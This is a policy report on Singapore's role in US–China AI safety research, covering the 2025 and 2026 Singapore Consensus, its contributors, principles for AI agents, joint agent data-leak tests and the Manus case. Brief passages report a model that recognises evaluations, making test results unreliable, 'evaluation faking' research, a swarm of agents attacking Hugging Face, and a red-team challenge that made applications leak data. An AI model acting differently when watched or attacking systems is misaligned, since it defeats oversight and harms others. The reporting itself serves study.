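The Consensus calls for systems that let an outside examiner test a model while guaranteeing that the examiner cannot obtain its weights and the developer cannot learn the questions in advance. A Chinese developer and an American examiner might then work together even if they don't trust each other very much.

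The result of the test depends on what the partners share. Bucknall and colleagues see little risk of exposing secrets by sharing general evaluation software, such as Inspect from the British AI safety institute or Moonshot from a Singapore foundation. A shared computing cluster is riskier because a partner could use it to build something harmful. American chip restrictions reflect the same worry, so a third country would need Washington's tolerance to offer such a cluster to researchers from both sides.

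#### Where sharing could leak capability

The tests themselves may be the most sensitive thing to share. To find out how dangerous a model can be, an examiner has to draw out its full abilities, and anyone can use the same methods to improve the model. For example, examiners find it useful to tell a model to "think step by step", but this instruction also raised scores on many tasks, and developers have since built it into some reasoning models. A good test for a dangerous ability also lets anyone who wants that ability measure their progress towards it. The Consensus similarly says that countries may want to share a warning that a model is dangerous, but that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be sensitive.

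Rivals could begin with less sensitive tests, such as those for false or biased answers. Multilingual tests would be a good candidate, because each side needs people who know the other's language and culture.

At least one problem listed in the Singapore Consensus, how to prevent harmful distillation of closed models, does badly on the test. There is a safety reason to solve it, since attackers can practise on a distilled copy before they attack the original. But better protection would also help whoever has the best closed models to keep their lead. After the American accusations against six Chinese firms in September 2026, a Chinese researcher who helped to stop harmful distillation might have had to justify doing so. The problem was easier to include in a list in April 2025 than it would be to work on together now.

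### Who put their names to it

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues, 2025) lists the eight planners first among its authors. The next four names are out of alphabetical order, probably because these people did much of the drafting and coordination. They are Stephen Casper of MIT, Mindermann of the Canadian institute Mila, and two of the host's officials, Lee Wan Sie and Vanessa Wilfred of IMDA.

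Company researchers also appear, among them Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI and Vidhisha Balachandran of Microsoft. Non-profit organisations that specialise in AI safety are prominent too, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, run by Malo Bourgon, and FAR.AI, run by Adam Gleave. People like these already thought the subject was important.

Accounts of who attended differ. Singapore officials report in *Strengthening global AI Safety* that over 100 experts from 11 countries took part. Davies describes the attendees as "leaders from 11 countries", which sounds more like a meeting of governments. The officials ran the meeting, and their account fits better with the rule that contributors acted as individuals.

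The role of the American government is less clear. According to some press accounts, the US AI safety institute attended the meeting, but the author list appears to include no US federal official. Both could be correct, since an official might have attended and commented without becoming an author. Either way, the Consensus is not evidence that the US government endorsed the research priorities.

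Davies reports that OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, all American companies or owned by one, sent people, but mentions no Chinese developer. Singapore's official accounts do not name one either. Employees of Chinese companies may have attended, but the Tsinghua academics who led the Chinese side of the planning cannot decide how DeepSeek or Alibaba tests its models.

### What the contributors agreed on

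*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from the Singapore Conference on AI, makes the fairly modest claim that it "aims to demonstrate substantial consensus" on which technical research is important. The organisers still welcome comments on the document. The word "demonstrate" suggests that they expected to find agreement. Their accounts describe no vote or procedure for recording dissent, so outsiders cannot tell which items participants argued about or who gave way.

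Some of those involved claimed broader agreement. Bengio spoke of "global convergence" on the technical challenges, and Tegmark said that "the Americans and the Chinese agree", as The Star reported. Bengio's statement is defensible if it refers to safety researchers. Tegmark's is too strong, because people who thought AI safety concerns were overblown had little reason to attend, and neither government had agreed to anything.

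The researchers' agreement was also less surprising than it looked after Paris, because many of the guests in Singapore would have known each other's work. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American papers on AI safety, and it still held that position when Bucknall and colleagues wrote, although most of these papers had no foreign author.

The breadth of the list also made agreement easier. Almost every entry includes suggestions for further research, and the Consensus does not rank the entries or attach budgets and deadlines to them. Nobody had to decide which problems should lose funding to others. Research funders make that choice every year, and a list on which almost everything is a priority would give them limited help.

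Bucknall and colleagues distinguish between coordination and collaboration. In coordination, people acknowledge shared views or pursue the same goals separately. In collaboration, they do the work together, as the American and British safety institutes did when they jointly tested an OpenAI model in 2024. The Singapore Consensus is coordination, because it gives researchers in Beijing and Berkeley a common description of the problems but lets them work separately.

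Tegmark thinks that research can produce political action. He told The Star that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev took the possibility of a nuclear winter seriously without anyone having to live through one. Teo also wanted the research to reach policymakers. A month later, on 28 May, she took the document to a closed meeting she chaired of ministers and senior officials from 18 countries and international organisations. Her summary, published as MDDI's *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable* (2025), records that the participants "acknowledged" the Consensus as important for future conversations. They also stressed the need for government-funded joint research, but the summary mentions no amount and no government that offered to pay.

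Incident reporting took 18 months to go from a topic that researchers from both countries supported to a proposal for a trial. The Consensus identified it as an area of mutual interest in 2025, and the officials at Teo's meeting discussed it that May. A year later experts met again to update the Consensus, according to IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026*. On 28 October 2026, at a virtual leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents (AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026)). The attack on Hugging Face that July had probably done more than the Consensus to persuade governments that they needed such a scheme.

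## What Singapore built on the 2025 agreement

The organisers of the 2025 meeting promised to keep updating the research priorities in the Singapore Consensus, calling it "a living document" in Singapore AISI's *Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI)*. To become a lasting channel between Chinese and Western researchers, the meeting had to bring people back and, preferably, give them something to work on together in between. People did come back, but the evidence that they worked together is much weaker.

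### The second exchange

Singapore held the second International Scientific Exchange on 18 and 19 May 2026. IMDA says it took place at a hotel on the resort island of Sentosa and gives the dates as 17 to 19 May, probably because it counts a preliminary day. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), the report published in July, had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

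In 2025 many guests were already in Singapore for ICLR. The 2026 exchange took place in the same week as ATxSummit, a technology event that matters more to officials and companies than to academics. Most researchers therefore needed a separate reason to fly in, but enough of them still came.

The new steering committee had 14 members, including all eight planners from 2025. The six newcomers included Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab, the computer scientist Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and Brian Tse, who founded Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. Five of the 14 came from Chinese organisations, four from American ones, three from Singapore and two from Canada.

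The committee also moved closer to governments and industry. None of its members worked for either in 2025, but the 2026 committee included Lee Wan Sie, an IMDA official, and Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an association that several large American AI companies set up. Zhou's laboratory has state backing and trains its own models. These people know more than most professors about what companies and ministries will accept, but they also have more institutional interests to protect.

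The secretariat had seven members: four from IMDA, two from Concordia AI and one from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that Tegmark co-founded. The same three organisations supplied five of the seven writing coordinators. This mix is useful because researchers in Beijing and Boston can each deal with an organiser who knows their institutions. Casper, Mindermann and Vanessa Wilfred of IMDA had also coordinated the writing in 2025, so the new edition could draw on their experience.

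The Future of Life Institute's involvement may, however, make the exchange harder to defend in Washington. The institute organised the 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems. An American official who opposes any slowdown could use the letter to dismiss the exchange as a campaign for a pause, even though the Consensus does not call for one.

### Who came and who did not

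The table compares the contributors to the 2026 report with those listed in *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025). It counts people in every role by the affiliation printed beside their names.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 11 | 13 |
| Planning or steering committee | 8 people | 14 people |
| Chinese companies | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei and RealAI, with 1 person each |
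| Tsinghua University | 8 people | 3 people |
| Shanghai AI Lab | 2 people | 5 people |
| Large American-owned AI developers | 11 people, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI | 6 people, from the same companies except xAI |
| US officials | 1, from New York City | None |

The arrival of Chinese companies is the most important change. In 2025 the Chinese contributors came mainly from universities and research institutes. An engineer at Alibaba or Huawei at least works for the same company as the people who decide how a commercial model is tested. The Abu Dhabi company G42 also sent someone for the first time.

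Five people from five companies is still a small group, and all contributors again took part as individuals. None was listed as being from DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, which make some of China's best-known models. It is also unclear from the affiliations where each person works. ByteDance has a large office in Singapore, so its contributor may not have had to travel from China. The same may be true of Alibaba's contributor. By the month of the exchange, some of Alibaba's AI staff needed approval to travel abroad.

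Two people came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under China's industry ministry. The ministry has published its own advice on AI agents, so CAICT's staff can bring what they hear in Singapore into Chinese rules.

The US government had nobody in a comparable position. The only American official listed in 2025 worked for New York City, and no official from any level of American government is listed in 2026, although Britain, the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea all had people there. Elham Tabassi, now at the Brookings Institution, previously led work on AI risk at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. She would know whom to contact at NIST but no longer represents it. Judging by the printed list, the exchange connects Chinese companies and a Chinese ministry's researchers with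 American companies and non-profits, and the US government has to hear about it from them.

### What changed in the text

The 2025 edition treated society's ability to withstand AI accidents and misuse as one part of control. The new edition makes "societal resilience" a fourth area alongside risk assessment, development and control. Casper and Mindermann explain that incidents had grown enough to show that prevention alone does not work. For example, new models had raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. The suggested research includes faster ways to fix such flaws, screening of commercial orders for synthetic DNA, and shared reporting of serious incidents.

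Resilience is a fairly good subject for cooperation between rivals, because helping a hospital recover faster from a cyberattack reveals nothing about its country's best model. Cybersecurity tools are harder to share, because a system that finds flaws for a defender can usually find them for an attacker too.

The new edition also gives more space to models with published weights, which by common benchmarks were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A dangerous ability that appears in a closed model may therefore be available to everyone within a year. The edition reports some progress, citing an experiment in which researchers removed text about biological hazards from a model's training data. That model was more than ten times as resistant to later attempts to teach it the subject as models that researchers had tried to make safe after training. Methods that make a finished model "unlearn"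 a subject are weaker, and several hundred steps of further training can undo even the best of them.

Open release is a delicate subject for a meeting of Chinese and American researchers. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its models, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep those of their best models private, so a call to restrict open release would favor some contributors' employers over others. The text avoids taking sides by treating the risks of open models as an area of mutual interest while also noting that open models help safety researchers and that closed models can concentrate power.

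Another priority is how to test a model that can tell it is being tested. Apollo Research, a British organisation, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 remarked so often on being evaluated that the results were not reliable evidence of how it would otherwise behave. The report cites this alongside work on "evaluation faking" by a Chinese team that included Pan Xudong of Fudan University, who contributed to the 2026 exchange. The two groups could recognise the same problem without sharing secrets.

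The new edition also comes closer to politics. It still excludes policy research, but a separate note sorts the priorities into seven areas that a minister would recognise, such as child safety, cyber misuse and AI agents in the economy. The conclusion argues that technical solutions need strong policies behind them, and that treating AI as a race between great powers benefits no country's people. The organisers avoided such statements in 2025. At home, a Chinese contributor could easily repeat the remark about the race, since Chinese officials already complain about American attempts to hold the country back, but an employee of an American company might find it more awkward to do so.

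The contributors still did not rank the research problems, and they now acknowledge that they disagree about which ones should come first.

### Ten principles for AI agents

A companion report covers AI agents, which can cause harm directly because they take actions as well as answer questions. It sets out ten principles, arranged by the stage at which they matter most.

An agent should be designed to have only the permissions its current task needs (least privilege), carry an identity that shows who authorised it (traceable identity), and leave a record of what it did (auditability). Before full release, developers should test the agent under realistic conditions and introduce it gradually (validated deployment), try to trick or hijack it (adversarial resilience), and study how errors spread when agents work in groups (multi-agent stability). Once the agent is in use, its operators should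 watch for behaviour outside its authorised limits (runtime assurance), be able to stop it and reverse its actions (interruptibility), be able to follow its reasoning (legibility), and have a person approve decisions that are hard to undo (human oversight).

The section on least privilege compares Chinese and American advice on AI agents and treats the overlap as a sign of convergence. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, can run on a user's own computer with all of that user's permissions. China's industry ministry told people not to give such agents administrator rights, and Huawei's cloud division warned that an attacker who took over the agent would control the whole machine. In the United States, NIST suggested matching an agent's permissions to how far its setting can be trusted, and Anthropic argued for limiting an agent's access to both files and the network, because an attacker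 could use either one to escape the limits on the other.

Most of the material was already public, which made the exercise safe under both countries' export rules. Developers also contributed comments, but a company could take part without describing an unreleased product. The convergence is less impressive than it might seem, because security engineers have recommended least privilege for decades and would probably have given the same advice about OpenClaw if nobody had met in Singapore.

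The report acknowledges that some of its principles rest on much weaker evidence, especially those for groups of agents. In July, the month the report appeared, the swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack was the year's most serious incident and involved hundreds of agents, whereas American and Chinese developers had agreed most easily on how to restrict a single agent.

### Who keeps the contact going

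Four organisations in Singapore do most of the work between exchanges. Two are state-owned or depend on state funding, and two are private.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute (Singapore AISI) develops ways to test AI systems. It grew out of the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which IMDA and the National Research Foundation, another public body, launched in 2022 with S$50 million. In September 2026 Teo welcomed an OpenAI article on safety standards that highlighted the institute, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. The institute's published joint tests have been with other governments' institutes, not with the Chinese developers who attended the exchange.

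The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that IMDA set up and owns, works with companies that use AI. Its early members included Google, IBM and Microsoft, and its executive director, Lee Wan Sie, is on the exchange's steering committee. Its "assurance sandbox" pairs companies that have built AI applications with specialist firms that test them. The foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* reports that the sandbox had covered 30 applications in 12 countries and territories by May 2026. One was a chatbot that helps junior doctors at Changi General Hospital find clinical guidelines. Another answered staff at a Thai bank group in Thai, English or a mixture of the two.

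These are useful tests of ordinary products, but they don't test whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon. They also give Singapore a commercial interest in the exchange. On the day the exchange opened, Teo announced a programme to accredit firms that test AI. AIDX, Knovel Engineering, Resaro and Vulcan had shown interest in accreditation, and all four had staff among the exchange's contributors. Some of the growth in participants therefore came from Singapore's testing industry rather than from the two rivals.

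The foundation did help publicise one piece of work that covered both Chinese and American practice. In May 2026, the Singapore government updated its guidance on AI agents with case studies from several companies, including Tencent, a Chinese internet company, and Workday, an American software company. Readers can compare how the two manage agents, but each company described its own practice, so they did not need to communicate with each other.

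Personal contact depends more on the two private groups. The Singapore AI Safety Hub brings local and visiting safety researchers together and had four people on the 2026 contributor list. Concordia AI has staff who can move between Chinese laboratories and English-speaking meetings. Before the second exchange, the two groups and Safe AI Forum, which organises dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists, held a workshop on revising the Consensus. According to Concordia AI's *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*, 38 people signed up, and newcomers did not need to have read the original. Participants discussed in small groups what the 2025 list had missed.

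Concordia AI hosted another event on 22 January 2026, during a week when a large academic AI conference had again brought researchers to the city. The programme in SGInnovate's *Frontier AI Safety in 2026* included an update on the International AI Safety Report and a presentation of Shanghai AI Lab's framework for managing extreme risks. An afternoon event like this is cheap to arrange and lets Western researchers question the people behind a Chinese document they might otherwise read only in summary.

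Who pays for the private groups is less clear. IMDA supported both events, and SGInnovate, a government-owned investor in technology companies, supported the one in January. It is unclear from the announcements whether this support included money, a room or only the use of a logo. This is worth clearing up for an organisation with Concordia AI's role, because American guests may ask whether Chinese state money is involved, and Chinese guests may ask about American donors.

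### Joint tests without the two rivals

Safety institutes have made the most progress in working together. In one project, the South Korean and Singapore institutes tested whether AI agents leak confidential information while doing office work. They published their first results in January 2026, in Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*, and a longer report in June.

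The agents had to carry out 12 routine tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival or finding something on a website. The testers looked for five kinds of mistake, such as not realising that a password is secret or sending an outsider something meant only for colleagues. The institutes had first agreed on the agent's main features, so that different results would not simply reflect differences in how each had built it. They also wanted to improve the testing method, because human and automated graders can judge the same answer differently (Singapore AISI, 2026).

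The agents sometimes finished a task correctly but mishandled the data along the way, according to the summary in Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). In those cases, they would have passed a test that checked only the final result. Singapore also ran a challenge in which people from 14 Asia-Pacific countries used English and regional languages to try to make AI applications leak data. The applications protected data inconsistently, and often less well outside English.

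A larger group has also tested agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya and the European Commission as participants, along with Singapore and South Korea. Singapore led the work on data leaks and fraud, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. This was the institutes' third joint exercise. They began testing together in 2024, before the first Singapore exchange, so the idea did not come from the Consensus.

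The United States and China are both missing from that list. Singapore has helped to show that institutes from different countries can agree on a test, run it and publish the results, but the two countries with the most powerful models have not yet done this together. The Korean–Singapore test would be a sensible one to copy because its tasks are harmless, its results would not help anyone build a weapon, and leaked passwords are a problem in both the United States and China.

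Standards bodies may be an easier venue for exchange, because export rules allow some work on published standards. In April 2026 a committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) met in Singapore to work on standards for testing AI. The American and Chinese national standards bodies are both ISO members, so their experts can edit the same text without a special arrangement between the two governments. But a draft can take several years to become a standard.

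In one small example of Chinese and American companies already writing something together, Alibaba has worked with Cisco and Okta on draft technical rules for proving that a user authorised an agent's action. The draft is intended for the body that sets internet standards. The companion report mentions the project, and one of the draft's authors is Liu Dapeng, probably the same person who represented Alibaba's expertise at the exchange. However, the draft dates from 2025, so the companies began work on it before the 2026 meeting.

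### The missing grants

Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, said she was encouraged by "offers of funding" for the projects that the Consensus had prioritised. She hoped that these projects would turn dialogue into action. She did not say who had made the offers, how much they were worth or which projects they would support.

Two months later, Casper and Mindermann still only hoped that the Consensus would "inform research funding". So far, no grant or joint experiment by Chinese and American contributors has publicly followed from the offers. A private donor can pay for research without announcing it, and a study that began after May 2026 might not be published until well into 2027. But a government that wanted to show results would have had good reason to name a funded project.

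The nearest candidate is an investment in research on groups of AI agents, which Google DeepMind, the American philanthropy Schmidt Sciences and several partners announced on 11 June 2026. Its subject matches one of the weakest parts of the companion report. But the announcement came only three weeks after the exchange, and funders rarely arrange a programme of this size that quickly, so they had probably planned it before the exchange.

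Singapore seems unlikely to fill the gap alone. Teo said in the same speech that the country could not outspend the largest investors in AI. It can pay for hotels, a secretariat and a modest testing institute, and has done so for two years running. A programme of joint laboratories would cost far more, and the rules on chips and code would restrict it.

Singapore's leaders have had more success taking the ideas to other governments. The United Nations Development Programme worked with IMDA and the Singapore AI Safety Hub to connect the 2026 exchange to the UN's dialogue on AI governance, where both the United States and China have a seat. In September, Wong and 21 other leaders called for shared reporting of serious incidents in a joint statement initiated by Norway and Finland, CNA reported. He proposed an international pilot in October.

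That pilot would be a better test of the channel than another conference. According to AsiaOne, Wong wants countries and companies to share the lessons of their failures. The most serious failures are likely to happen inside American and Chinese companies, whose staff have now sat in the same room in Singapore. If those companies do not report their failures, other countries will mostly be sharing information from news coverage.

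## How Singapore balances between the United States and China

American and Chinese companies are more likely to join the incident-reporting pilot that Wong proposed if their governments trust Singapore. Singapore has security ties with Washington and trade ties with Beijing, and it tries to keep both. It also hopes to make money by hosting work from both sides.

### Why both sides go there

Singapore is easy to enter and work in. The government offers a special visa for AI specialists and tax breaks for companies that register intellectual property there. Ordinary employment passes sometimes come through within three days, Huang Lin told Reuters for a report that AsiaOne carried in early 2026. Her firm, Link-da, has helped about 50 Chinese AI-related companies set up in Singapore since 2024. Some American companies would rather hire foreign engineers in Singapore because US work visas have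 become slower, more expensive and less predictable. Many Singaporeans speak both English and Mandarin, which helps visitors from either side.

As a result, many of the people a safety workshop would want to invite already live in the city. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's Superintelligence Labs have offices there, and Anthropic was planning one, Reuters reported. Chinese founders have come too. Two former Alibaba executives set up Topview, an AI video company, in Singapore because they expected foreign customers to worry about Chinese government oversight.

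Singapore's government also has a financial interest in the American developer Anthropic. Its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a $30 billion fundraising round for the company, whose chief executive has since described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger. GIC does not organise the safety exchanges, and a fund of its size invests in many companies. But a Chinese official looking for a reason to doubt Singapore's neutrality could cite the investment.

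### Trust as an economic strategy

Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in Teo's ministry, explained the commercial side in a speech on 24 September 2026. He said Singapore became an international financial centre, despite its small domestic market, because companies and investors from different parts of the world could operate there with confidence. He wants it to do something similar with AI by becoming very good at turning other people's AI into useful products, rather than trying to accumulate the most computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026).

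Tan argues that safety is a business need. If an AI agent buys something on a customer's behalf, the bank needs to know who authorised the purchase and who pays if it was a mistake. Tan said such questions were "becoming requirements for commerce". The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the financial regulator, is working with Mastercard, Visa and Ant International on common ways to identify agents across their payment networks. Mastercard and Visa are American, while Ant International grew out of the Chinese company Ant Group. All three stand to gain if customers trust the agents, so the regulator can appeal to their commercial interests to get them to cooperate.

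Singapore also has little power to regulate the most advanced models, because it does not make them. Teo told a panel in New Delhi in February 2026 that small states cannot dictate the rules for systems that originate elsewhere, but they can turn scientific findings into policy. She compared this to the separation distances between aircraft on runways, which regulators set only after long research and simulation, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). She also wanted countries to adopt compatible standards, so that companies would not have to pay to meet different rules in each market. Singapore has good reason to host the researchers who do the tests, because it gets early access to findings that it will need for its own rules and some influence over what the researchers study.

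### Tan's three proposals

In the same speech, Tan proposed three areas where governments could agree even if they regulate AI differently, so that "competition does not become recklessness".

He first said that countries need credible tests of what models can do and more consistency in what those tests measure, especially for models that could help with cyber operations or biological research, or act on their own. Next, they should agree on when a developer must add safeguards, for instance after a test shows that a model has crossed an important capability threshold. The safeguards he proposed included limiting the tools a model can use, logging what it does, and making sure an operator can intervene. Finally, governments should share information about serious failures and keep communication channels open "even when competition is intense".

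The Singapore Consensus covers all three topics, and evaluation is the hardest for rivals to share. Tan did not say who would write the tests or see the results. An official who wants both American and Chinese support is probably wise to leave that open for now.

Tan made these proposals at the FutureChina Global Forum, a conference run by Business China, a non-profit organisation that promotes ties between Singapore and China. On a panel at the same event, Zhang Hongjiang, a visiting professor at Tsinghua, recalled that the United States and the Soviet Union came to see the need for communication as their nuclear arsenals grew. But he pointed out that AI is harder to monitor because nobody can observe it the way they can a physical weapon. Singapore's chief AI officer, He Ruimin, thought that criminals using capable models were probably a worse danger today than models escaping control.

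That same month, Singapore backed the Finnish–Norwegian call for control of frontier AI models. Its ministers could argue for much the same measures at a China-focused business forum and in a statement initiated by two members of the American-led NATO alliance. Singapore can do this more easily with incident reporting than it could with export controls, because neither Washington nor Beijing has to give up an advantage to support incident reporting.

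### Agreements with each capital

Singapore has formally joined one American-led AI initiative but has not yet joined its Chinese counterpart. On 12 December 2025 it signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington, along with Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and the United States. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2025) calls the declaration non-binding and says its aims are prosperity, technological progress and economic security.

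Pax Silica is mainly about the supply chains behind AI, including minerals, energy, chips and data centres. *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain* (Ng, 2025) reports that the signatories also agreed to encourage partnerships on frontier models. Safety research is not among the fields the article lists. But the US State Department describes the initiative as building a new consensus on economic security among "allies and trusted partners", which officials in Beijing can take to mean that the partners do not trust China.

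Durante, an analyst at the National University of Singapore, told Fortune (2025) that the initial group's small size would help its members coordinate early on sensitive issues. He thought further growth would depend on whether Pax Silica developed practical mechanisms, such as financing or common standards. It grew quickly in any case. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (Kertai, 2026) puts the number of signatories at 25 by August 2026, although The Straits Times put the membership at 24 in September. Singapore's signature is now a little less conspicuous because it is one of many.

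China's counterpart is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body in Shanghai that 29 countries founded in July 2026. Singapore was not a founder, but The Business Times' *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses* notes that five other members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) were, including Indonesia and Malaysia. The article attributes the different choices within ASEAN to each country's development needs and existing technology partnerships, and finds no clear division into camps.

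On 9 September Teo told Parliament that Singapore had received an invitation to WAICO and would consider it. Singapore seems not to have announced a decision since. The delay does not necessarily mean that it prefers the United States, because signing a non-binding declaration commits a government to very little, whereas an intergovernmental organisation has a founding agreement and may expect more of its members. Even so, both governments will have noticed that Singapore was a founding signatory of the American initiative but did not join the Chinese one at its founding.

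Teo's answer to two members of Parliament (MDDI, 2026) is a good example of how Singapore words its position. They had asked how the country placed itself between Pax Silica and WAICO. Teo replied that it was "less meaningful to make one-to-one comparisons between individual initiatives" and that the overall relationship with each partner mattered more. She then listed other arrangements. Singapore has a Cyber Dialogue with the United States and a Digital Policy Dialogue with China. It started a digital programme within the Forum of Small States, a group of 108 UN members, and Teo sits with Americans and Chinese on an AI commission set up by the UN's telecommunications agency.

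This wording lets Singapore join initiatives one at a time and explain each on its own merits. In January 2026, the government justified joining Pax Silica by citing investment opportunities in advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure, without mentioning China. In a follow-up answer, Teo said it was too early to know which standards bodies would become influential, so Singapore would watch them all and look for ways to make their standards work together, the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reported. Most companies in Singapore also operate abroad, so any split would cost them money.

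The approach works only if neither Washington nor Beijing insists on the comparison that Teo declined to make, and there are signs that they might. In August 2026 Reuters reported that American officials were preparing to warn a dozen countries that they would lose their place in Pax Silica if they signed up to the Chinese framework. The South China Morning Post reported that Chinese officials had lobbied ASEAN governments heavily and offered "exclusive privileges" to early supporters. The Straits Times' *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc* (2026) includes both reports but does not say whether Singapore was among the dozen. If it was, its answer to WAICO would have much more serious consequences than Teo's description suggests.

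### Manus leaves China

Manus, which makes general-purpose AI agents, shows how far Beijing will go when it thinks technology is leaving through Singapore. The company became famous in 2025, and its annual recurring revenue reached $100 million eight months after its product launched, according to Small's *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus* (2026).

Later that year the company moved from China to Singapore. It dismissed most of its Chinese staff, kept some core engineers and stopped offering its service in China, according to *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. On 29 December Meta announced that it would buy Manus. Reuters put the price at about $2 billion.

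The Chinese authorities then investigated whether the sale broke their rules on export controls and technology transfer. The Financial Times reported that they barred the founders from leaving China from March 2026. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, announced that the government had prohibited the purchase and ordered the companies to undo it. A commerce ministry spokesman said that China supported international business and technological cooperation as long as companies followed Chinese law.

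By then Manus was a Singapore company with an American buyer. Beijing still used its foreign investment review, which suggests that it cared more about where the technology and founders came from than where the company was now based. American export rules treat technology that moves abroad in much the same way.

Undoing the deal took months because the two companies had already begun to merge their operations. From the beginning of June, Meta barred Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Meta also told its employees not to start new projects with Manus's tools. The founders and investors bought the company back, according to an AFP report cited in Exame's *Sob pressão de Pequim, IA Manus se separa da Meta* (2026).

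On 11 August Manus announced that it was preparing to become independent again (CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026)). Within a week the Financial Times reported that Beijing planned to lift the travel ban on Manus's founders and that the company would stay in Singapore, according to RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026). It is unclear whether the founders have since been able to travel. Manus resumed independent operations on 1 September.

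The company did not suffer much commercially. On 8 October its parent, Butterfly Effect, said it had raised more than $500 million. Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round and Tencent took part, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars. Manus could therefore keep its Singapore base and raise plenty of money, but it could not come under American ownership.

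Small writes that the order alarmed founders and investors who had hoped to do the same thing. They called this "Singapore-washing", which meant moving a Chinese company to Singapore to escape interference from both Beijing and Washington. Tan Yinglan, who runs the investment firm Insignia Ventures Partners, told Reuters that the move works for Chinese founders only if they have given up their Chinese passports, employ no engineers in China, and have their company's revenue, data and headquarters outside China. Few Chinese founders are likely to meet all these conditions.

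### MiroMind

A second company, MiroMind, also ran into trouble, though it is not known to have sold itself to anyone. It moved out of China and opened offices in Singapore, Japan and the United States. Chinese authorities then told it not to send talent abroad, according to a Washington Post report cited by Reuters. Its parent company, Shanda, would say only that it develops AI projects across several countries. Shanda's chief executive, Chen Tianqiao, wrote on LinkedIn that regulation, geopolitics and public scrutiny were changing too fast for most AI companies to adapt.

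The evidence on MiroMind is much thinner than the evidence on Manus. It comes from one newspaper's account, and the Chinese commerce ministry did not answer Reuters' questions. If the account is accurate, MiroMind matters more than Manus to anyone who organises research visits, because an instruction about talent, unlike an investment review that stops a sale, can prevent an engineer from working in the Singapore office for even six months.

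### A bridge or a refuge

Calling Singapore neutral may mean that it brings Americans and Chinese together, or that it lets both get away from their governments. Brad Gastwirth, head of research at the technology firm Circular Technology, told Reuters that Singapore was becoming "a neutral hub" for AI companies from both countries. Reuters suggested that many companies now saw the city more as a place to keep both powers at a distance than as a bridge between them.

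Some evidence supports the first view. Tan Kiat How wants open channels between competitors, the payment companies are working on a common system, and the safety exchanges list Huawei and OpenAI staff together as contributors. Singapore's ministers also deal openly with both governments, which would be awkward for a country that offered itself mainly as a hiding place.

Many companies, however, have moved to Singapore to gain distance. Kerry Goh, the chief executive of Kamet Capital, which invested in Topview, said that foreign clients were reassured when a start-up kept its intellectual property in Singapore, because neither China nor the United States could then control it. He said this before the April order against Manus, which makes his view look too optimistic. It was doubtful even then, since American export rules can apply to technology in Singapore.

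Chinese companies that move to Singapore to distance themselves from China may also make it less useful as a bridge between China and the West. Beijing has much more reason to worry about an engineer who takes valuable knowledge to an American company than about a professor who attends a two-day meeting and flies home. But if officials begin to see every trip to Singapore as a possible attempt to leave for good, they may stop professors from going too.

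Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, warned in comments to Reuters that the United States, China or both might come to see Singapore as "a grey space for technology transfers" that they do not allow, including transfers that happen when people change jobs. He said this could lead to restrictions on Singapore itself.

The government does not seem to have answered Chong directly. In the same Reuters report, a spokesperson for the Economic Development Board, the agency that courts foreign investors, said that Singapore's business environment had attracted firms of different sizes and origins, which does not address the risk. Teo came closer in Parliament, arguing that a dispute over one company or initiative need not damage the rest of Singapore's relationship with China or the United States if that relationship is good enough overall. The Manus case gives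 her argument some support, because Beijing acted against the deal and the founders but, as far as is known, took no measures against Singapore.

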